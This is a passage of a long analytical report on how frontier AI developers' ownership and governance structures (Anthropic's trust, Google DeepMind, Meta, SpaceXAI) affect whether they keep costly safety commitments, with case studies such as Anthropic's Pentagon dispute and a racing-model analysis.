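The trust's directors could stop the chief executive from releasing the model if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed. They could order him to keep withholding it or replace him, and the founders could not remove them through the general vote. If one of the four sided with the founders, the model could be released unless the trust quickly replaced that director. The trust's directors might also want to release the model themselves, since their duty is to balance profit and public benefit, not to minimise risk above all else.

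The staff could then decide the dispute. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Many employees would have seen their shares lose half their value. They might still support the delay, because many joined a company that advertised its concern for safety. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 after nearly all its staff turned against it, and Anthropic's rules appear to give its staff a formal way to exert similar pressure without threatening to quit.

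Rijo reports that employees who quit for a competitor would lose their Class E votes. The shares carry no claim on profits, so this would hardly discourage anyone from leaving. The rule mainly stops people who work for a rival from voting on Anthropic's affairs.

### Protection from investors, or power for seven people?

Wise (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one can outvote the seven founders, while Anthropic presents the structure as a way to protect its mission. The two descriptions are compatible, since the founders' share stops investors from forcing a release but also from objecting if the founders become careless.

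The founders have both a personal and a charitable interest in the share price. Each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A founder who keeps that pledge would still have about $4 billion. If the share price halved, the founder would lose about $2 billion and the causes receiving the rest would lose about $8 billion.

The pledges therefore reduce the founders' personal reason to maximise the share price, but they do not remove the pressure to release models. A founder who wants to fund medical research or fight poverty still has an altruistic reason to want the shares to rise.

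Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund creates a similar incentive for the company. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5% of the shares, and the board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the fund's share to 7%, worth $105 billion, more than double its starting value. In the withheld-model scenario, the fund would lose about $35 billion. Directors who wanted to release the model could cite this as a loss to the public as well as to shareholders.

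Class F also separates the founders' control from their wealth. Lichtenberg observes that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Founders who did so would find it easier to accept a fall in the share price for the sake of safety, but they would also lose less if they made a reckless decision that ruined the company.

The trust is the main formal check on Anthropic's founders, since the company has never been a charity and no attorney general supervises its mission, as those of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's. Four determined directors could replace the chief executive, but the check is limited because one board seat needs outside approval and the founders may be able to overrule the trust with the staff's help.

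Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. The hardest test for the trust would be a dispute in which the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors did not. No such dispute has become public.

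## Developers controlled by a parent company or one person

At Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the controlling owner decides whether to release a model, so investors do not have to pressure anyone into releasing one. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of them at SpaceX. None of these companies has a foundation or trust with power over its board. The controlling owner can drop the company's voluntary commitments at any time, unless a law, a contract or a staff revolt prevents it.

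### DeepMind's attempt at independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised the founders that it would not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board would oversee it. The founders had the best claim to enforce these promises, but they now worked for Google. Press reports in 2019 described a signed agreement that gave the board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google has not published the agreement, and DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell how firmly either promise bound Google.

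DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a stronger guarantee of independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* covers the same report. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the AI they hoped to build, and Google replied that it had invested too much to give up control. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

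DeepMind had little leverage over Google, which owned it and covered its large losses. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and computers. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the research and probably most of the staff. OpenAI's employees had more leverage in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The merged lab, Google DeepMind, announced a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research, a separate role from deciding whether a product is too dangerous to sell.

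Google increased its control over DeepMind again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, moved from chief executive to chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily management and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*. Engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Even if it does, freedom to choose research projects does not let DeepMind turn down a customer that Google wants.

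### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles were company policy, so Google could change them without anyone else's consent.

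Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but Google decides whether a project meets them.

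Google also had a commercial reason to drop the list. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had begun offering models to the US military or its contractors.

Some employees criticised the change on internal message boards, but there was no revolt on the scale of the one in 2018. Protest had become riskier, since Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after demonstrations against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year, about 200 DeepMind employees also signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts, without success.

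In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz recounts the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher. Turner says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz calls this a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind in 2014 on condition that nothing like it would happen.

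Hassabis had also signed the blog post that explained the end of the weapons pledge. He may have changed his mind about military work or decided that he could not prevent it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because an executive who wants to keep his influence inside a company has good reason not to criticise it in public.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. On April 1, 2026, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of Class B and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). His shares amounted to about 13.5% of the company. He could sell almost a third of them and keep his majority, even though Class B shares generally lose their extra votes when sold.

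Zuckerberg is also Meta's chair and chief executive. Meta classes the other eleven directors as independent, but he has enough votes to replace any of them.

At the 2026 annual meeting, an investment firm's pension plan asked Meta to move to one vote per share. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that the proposal failed by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. The proposal was a request, so a majority would not have bound the board.

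Giving other shareholders more power would not necessarily make Meta more careful with AI. By the same calculation, only about a third of their votes supported a report on the risks of how Meta obtains and uses data for AI, and about a fifth supported a data protection assessment of its chatbots. Both proposals would have failed even if Zuckerberg had not voted.

Meta's policy on open models shows how much depends on Zuckerberg. In July 2024 he published a letter arguing that releasing models openly was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, because more powerful AI raised new safety concerns. In 2026 Meta gave away Muse Spark Open but kept other models in its new Muse family closed. Companies that had built products on Meta's open models had no say in the change.

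Closing a model can be more cautious, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. It also makes the model harder for competitors to copy. Zuckerberg could have had either motive or both, and he could reverse the policy again next year.

Meta has one semi-independent body, the Oversight Board, which it created to review decisions about what people may post. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The pension plan's proposal quotes the Oversight Board's complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board could publish that criticism but had no power to restore the old policy.

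### SpaceXAI and Musk

SpaceXAI began in 2023 as xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The press did not report xAI's change until 2025. Because Musk controlled xAI, the company was unlikely to keep the status once he no longer wanted it.

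SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and growing trouble with regulators after its chatbot spread sexualised images. An independent startup in that position might have had to accept new investors' conditions, which could have included better safeguards or faster releases. Musk could instead support xAI with SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites.

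SpaceX went public in June 2026, but Musk kept control. The company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes at 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares offered to them, as SpaceX later announced they had. Like Zuckerberg, Musk owns Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect at least 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. In a letter covered by Fortune (2026), fund overseers objected that Musk could be fired only if he voted for it himself.

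Musk can vote about 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned. Without them he would still have about 78% of the votes. He earns about 302 million of these shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres in space with an enormous amount of computing power. At the expected offering price of $135, those 302 million shares would be worth about $41 billion. They therefore give Musk a large personal incentive to keep expanding SpaceX's AI business, beyond the incentive from the shares he already owns.

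The company's rules also make him hard to sue. Shareholders who want to bring a case on SpaceX's behalf must together own 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at that price. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million worth of shares can sue over the directors' balancing duty. Funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, own about 3.8% of SpaceX, and Google owns a little under 5%, but most other shareholders would have to join with many others to reach 3%. Shareholders who met the threshold would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, and dropping a voluntary safety promise would rarely qualify.

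### Who could stop the controller?

| Developer | Who can drop a commitment | Who could overrule them from inside | Suits on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Alphabet's board, or its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes | No minimum stake |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board in principle, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors | No minimum stake |
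| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | The board in principle, but Musk can replace the directors and only Class B can remove him | 3% of all shares |

Google has the strongest internal check of the three, because Pichai is an employee the board can dismiss. Page and Brin could also object if Pichai dropped a promise they cared about. But neither they nor the board has a duty to put safety above profit, and DeepMind's own leaders have no veto.

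Courts can punish some broken promises after the harm has occurred. The proposal for equal votes at Meta cites a $190 million settlement, reached in November 2025, over claims that directors had failed to oversee how the company handled users' data. That case involved alleged violations of the law, so it offers little help to someone trying to enforce a voluntary pledge. Under SB 53, California can fine all three developers, but only for breaking safety frameworks that they write themselves.

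Employees have had more success at least once, when their protest against Project Maven led to the weapons pledge. They still have some leverage because frontier researchers are scarce. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The engineers who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to recruitment by rivals, frustration at falling behind on coding and the chance to own shares before a listing. Staff who leave for those reasons put pressure on Google to move faster.

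### Can a rich owner better afford restraint?

The best argument for these structures is that a startup short of cash may have to release a model to survive, while one with a rich parent can wait. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) observes that the sale to Google gave DeepMind a parent that "prints cash", something OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for. Meta made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025, almost entirely from a business that does not depend on selling access to models.

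A controlling founder can also ignore the stock market. Meta's board argues that its share structure lets managers focus on the long term. In October 2025, Meta lost $214 billion in market value because its AI spending alarmed investors, according to the proposal for equal votes. Zuckerberg's own shares would have accounted for about $29 billion of that loss, but Meta went on to spend more. He could ignore a similar fall caused by a safety delay if he thought the delay was worth it.

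Google has sometimes used this freedom to hold back. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. The contract would have brought in at most about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue at the time. Google also lacked some required security approvals, so it might not have won anyway.

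Google announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because of concerns about safety and its own reputation. This caution put Google at a disadvantage when ChatGPT became popular, and it hurried to release a competing chatbot, Bard, in early 2023. Google had more than enough money to keep waiting, but its leaders feared losing users to OpenAI.

Military contracts provide a closer comparison between a rich company and a startup. In early 2026, Anthropic still depended on private investors, but it risked its federal business by refusing to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes. If Turner's account is right, Google accepted terms like those Anthropic had refused, although it could have absorbed the loss of government business far more easily.

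## What happened when a commitment became expensive

Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though some of its investors wanted a compromise. This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer keeping a promise that had become expensive. The other cases are harder to judge, mostly because the developer rewrote the promise before keeping it became expensive, or because there is no sign that anyone powerful wanted it dropped.

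A commitment is fairly tested only when keeping it costs the company money and someone pushes the company to break it. Anthropic's promise to keep advertising out of Claude hasn't faced that test yet, because the company's revenue has grown very quickly without advertisements and no large shareholder has publicly asked for them. Its record so far shows little about what it would do under pressure.

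### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic had called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

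The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that promise.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic pauses training and release | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |
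| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended for the industry |
| When a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such requirement; the new threshold is a model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

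Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results did little to persuade governments or other developers to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. The think tank RAND, for example, describes its own strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

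In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. It had met the old policy's requirements in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at what it considered a reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it expected the next steps to be much more expensive.

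Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the footnote gave it a way out, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered costly safeguards.

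But they also point out that Anthropic could have promised to set a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or to require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could keep either promise without giving up much, whatever its rivals did, so competition does not explain why it made neither.

None of these accounts mentions investors asking for the change. The timing leaves some room for suspicion, because Anthropic raised $30 billion that month and a promise to stop training could worry anyone buying its shares. But competition explains the change well enough without investor pressure. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

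Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees were not yet a majority of directors in February. The changelog in a later edition of the policy (2026) lists four more versions by July 8.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Dario Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss a different commitment, Anthropic's limits on government use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

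In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

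The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply-chain risk label is for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation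 or punishment" would change its position.

The contract itself was a small part of the cost. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year was about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate of about $19 billion at the time. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been more than a tenth of the run rate. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

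Amodei (2026) was more reassuring to customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them because it applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Both accounts can be right, since the court estimate assumed that the wider ban on contractors would also stand. An injunction blocked that ban within a month, and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously. The refusal therefore cost the company much less than it had reason to fear at the time.

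### Two designations, two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to bring two cases. The cases have produced opposite results.

On August 27, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge found it hard to reconcile the claim that Anthropic was dangerous with the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

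The case under the other law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation. The court called the harm to Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted by MeriTalk. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law was about sabotage by hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

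The cases depend partly on what Anthropic could do to a model. The appeals court's majority accepted that the company's influence over its models was a security risk. The California judge found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a model before delivery. The judge saw no evidence that it would, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

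Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by June, according to Fortune (2026), and about 90% of its classified AI work by September, according to Constantin. Anthropic kept its promise but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and its limits now do little to restrict what the Pentagon can do with AI from other suppliers.

### What the investors did

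Anthropic's investors had a lot to lose. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) counted more than 200 investors and reported that half of their money had arrived the month before. Some lobbied privately for a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Other investors called people they knew in the administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban on Anthropic's products at all Pentagon contractors. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

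Reuters reports that investors told Anthropic executives they supported the company and wanted a solution, but it does not describe investors demanding that Anthropic give up the two limits. Some investors thought Amodei could no longer give in, because he would lose employees and customers who admired his stance.

The large investors did very little in public. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth that it was "concerned", without naming Anthropic. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. The investors' silence may not have meant disapproval, since one told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse.

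Neither Reuters nor Albergotti reports what Google did. Google's interests were mixed because it was a large shareholder in Anthropic and also competed with it for the Pentagon's business.

The smaller investors disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought it was right even if it lost money. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the limits but warned that America's adversaries accepted far fewer constraints. These six cannot represent hundreds of investors.

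The investors also could not easily have forced a decision, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and did not need their money that spring. They had more influence over its plans to list its shares, which depended on continued growth in sales to businesses.

Amazon's most consequential reported intervention came in June. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on one unnamed source, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who warned officials about security risks in Anthropic's newest models. That week the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. If the source is right, a major shareholder helped make the case for restricting Anthropic's products, which is the opposite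 of what critics of investors usually fear. It is unclear how much Jassy's warning influenced the order.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, told a conference that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and was trying to get the designation removed.

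The wording of the limits may explain why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI while punishing Anthropic for the same ones. Altman said the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy", and defence officials told Albergotti that Anthropic's exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. The Pentagon would have little reason to object to a contract that only repeats the law. Amodei's concern about surveillance, however, was that existing law did not cover what AI could do, so such a contract would not have addressed it.

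In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. But OpenAI's limits have not passed a comparable test, because OpenAI gained business by signing and there is no public sign that it has had to refuse the Pentagon anything. In an abstract on LexBlog, Goldblatt attributes the difference between the two companies to their leaders' conviction, not their corporate form.

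### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI made an unusually specific safety promise in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new superalignment team, which would work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The work was to take four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received the promised compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

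The pledge should have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and its total tripled every year, the 20 units it pledged would have been about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. But OpenAI never published a way to measure its progress, so managers could postpone the team's share without clearly breaking the promise on any particular day.

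Keeping the pledge meant giving up chips that could train new models or serve paying customers. The opposition seems to have come from other teams at OpenAI that wanted those chips. There is no public evidence that Microsoft or another investor asked OpenAI to break the pledge. But investors did expect growth, and a manager choosing between a product and long-term research would have known that without being told. The dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023 had also left Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, in a much weaker position.

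### The clause on rivals' safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy at the time. The company added that it might adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

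This clause makes a safety promise easier to keep by changing what counts as keeping it. If a competitor gained customers by releasing a less protected model, OpenAI could respond without breaking its own rules. The requirement to announce any adjustment is a useful protection because it would let outsiders check OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, so it has not shown how strictly it would apply the conditions. The clause refers only to competitors. Investors might benefit from it, but that is not evidence that they asked for it.

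### Models held back from release

Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Under Project Glasswing, the company offered Mythos for defensive security work, briefed government officials and provided some resources for free. Selling Mythos to everyone would presumably have brought in much more money, at least at first.

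This was a costly choice, but no published account describes investors pressing for a wider release. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution. A serious attack carried out with Mythos could have damaged its reputation and led to lawsuits, and a careful launch helped it rebuild relations with a government it was suing. By mid-June it had released Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to stop people from using it to find software vulnerabilities. The June order followed because officials believed people could bypass that safeguard.

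Anthropic's safety policy normally leaves such decisions to executives, so the trustees had only a limited formal role. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The trustees may still have influenced the decision through private advice.

Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

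Anthropic's point about internal use matters for judging the cost of withholding a model, because a developer that does so loses sales but can still use the model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan, and as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Keeping a model internal may therefore cost a developer much less than stopping its development. Investors also have less reason to object, since they benefit if the next model arrives sooner.

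### Which pressures explain the outcomes

Within one week in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and refused to drop its limits on military use. Its chief executive, Amodei, and its investors were the same in both cases, so neither his character nor shareholder pressure alone can explain both outcomes.

The two promises differed in what Anthropic would achieve and lose by keeping them. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier during a long pause, and rivals might have built the same models anyway. The limits on military use applied to two uses by one customer, and Anthropic could keep competing everywhere else. Breaking those limits would also have been much more visible than breaking the promise to pause. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) warned before the deadline that if Amodei gave in, he could lose the trust of the talented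 researchers who had joined because of the company's promises.

It is hard to separate conviction from self-interest in the Pentagon case. In the days after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record day for new users. Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, but he knew he was risking billions of dollars and a confrontation with the president. Conviction therefore remains the best explanation, though support from staff and customers made it easier to act on. Google's leaders, by contrast, had dropped their company's weapons pledge a year earlier.

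The government had more influence than investors over what happened to Anthropic in 2026. In February it pressed the company to loosen its limits, and in June it restricted who could use the company's models. It could order agencies to stop buying from Anthropic and could forbid sales to foreigners, which no shareholder could do. Investors mostly reacted to the government's decisions.

Competition best explains the end of Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's clause on rivals, partly because both companies gave it as their reason. Such statements deserve some scepticism, since a company would rather blame its competitors than its shareholders. But even a nonprofit would have faced this competitive pressure.

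The public record probably understates investors' influence. Suppose investors privately asked developers to weaken ten promises and the developers agreed eight times. Those eight changes would look like ordinary policy revisions, while the two refusals might become public disputes. Someone who counted only the disputes would conclude that investors always fail. The emails in Anthropic's lawsuit have the same limitation, because they show what Amodei wrote to the Pentagon but not what he discussed with Jassy.

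The more people who would have known about investor pressure, the more the lack of reports counts as evidence against it. Reuters found seven people willing to describe investors' private lobbying within days of the Pentagon's announcement. If many of Anthropic's 200 or more investors had campaigned against the promise to pause, someone would probably have told a reporter. But a single conversation between two chief executives could easily have stayed secret.

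| Promise or restraint | Cost of keeping it | Who pressed against it | Who decided | Outcome | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Delayed models and perhaps its place at the frontier | No known demand; rivals kept advancing | The board, on a proposal from executives | Dropped in February 2026, before it required a long pause | Competition and weak regulation |
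| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions in other sales | The Pentagon and the president; some investors wanted a compromise | Amodei | Kept, but the Pentagon moved to other suppliers | Conviction, with support from staff and customers |
| OpenAI: similar limits on military use | None known; it gained a contract | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses | Altman | Included in the agreement, according to Altman | Not yet tested |
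| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for superalignment | Chips for products and new models | Apparently other teams inside OpenAI | OpenAI's managers | Reportedly never delivered; team dissolved in May 2024 | Commercial priorities inside the company |
| OpenAI: safeguards that don't depend on rivals | Slower releases and lost customers | No known demand | OpenAI's managers | Exception added in April 2025; no known use | Competition |
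| Anthropic: limited access to Mythos | Sales to the general public | No known demand | Executives, under the safety policy | Limited release in April 2026; Fable 5 followed by June | Safety concerns and fear of liability |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: stronger models kept internal | Lost sales, partly offset by internal use | No known demand from investors | Each company's executives | Undecided in early December 2026 | Too early to judge |

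## How the number of rivals affects what one developer can promise

Even a developer free of investor pressure can find a safety promise too costly to keep. If it holds back a model, its customers can buy a similar one from a rival, and the public may be no safer than if the developer had released its own. The more rivals a developer has, the less it can achieve by holding back alone.

### The racing model

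*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

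A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable e measures hostility between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams have a reason to keep cutting until the two are equal. This happens at a safety level of 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%.

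For n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The results change if teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
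|---|---|---|---|---|
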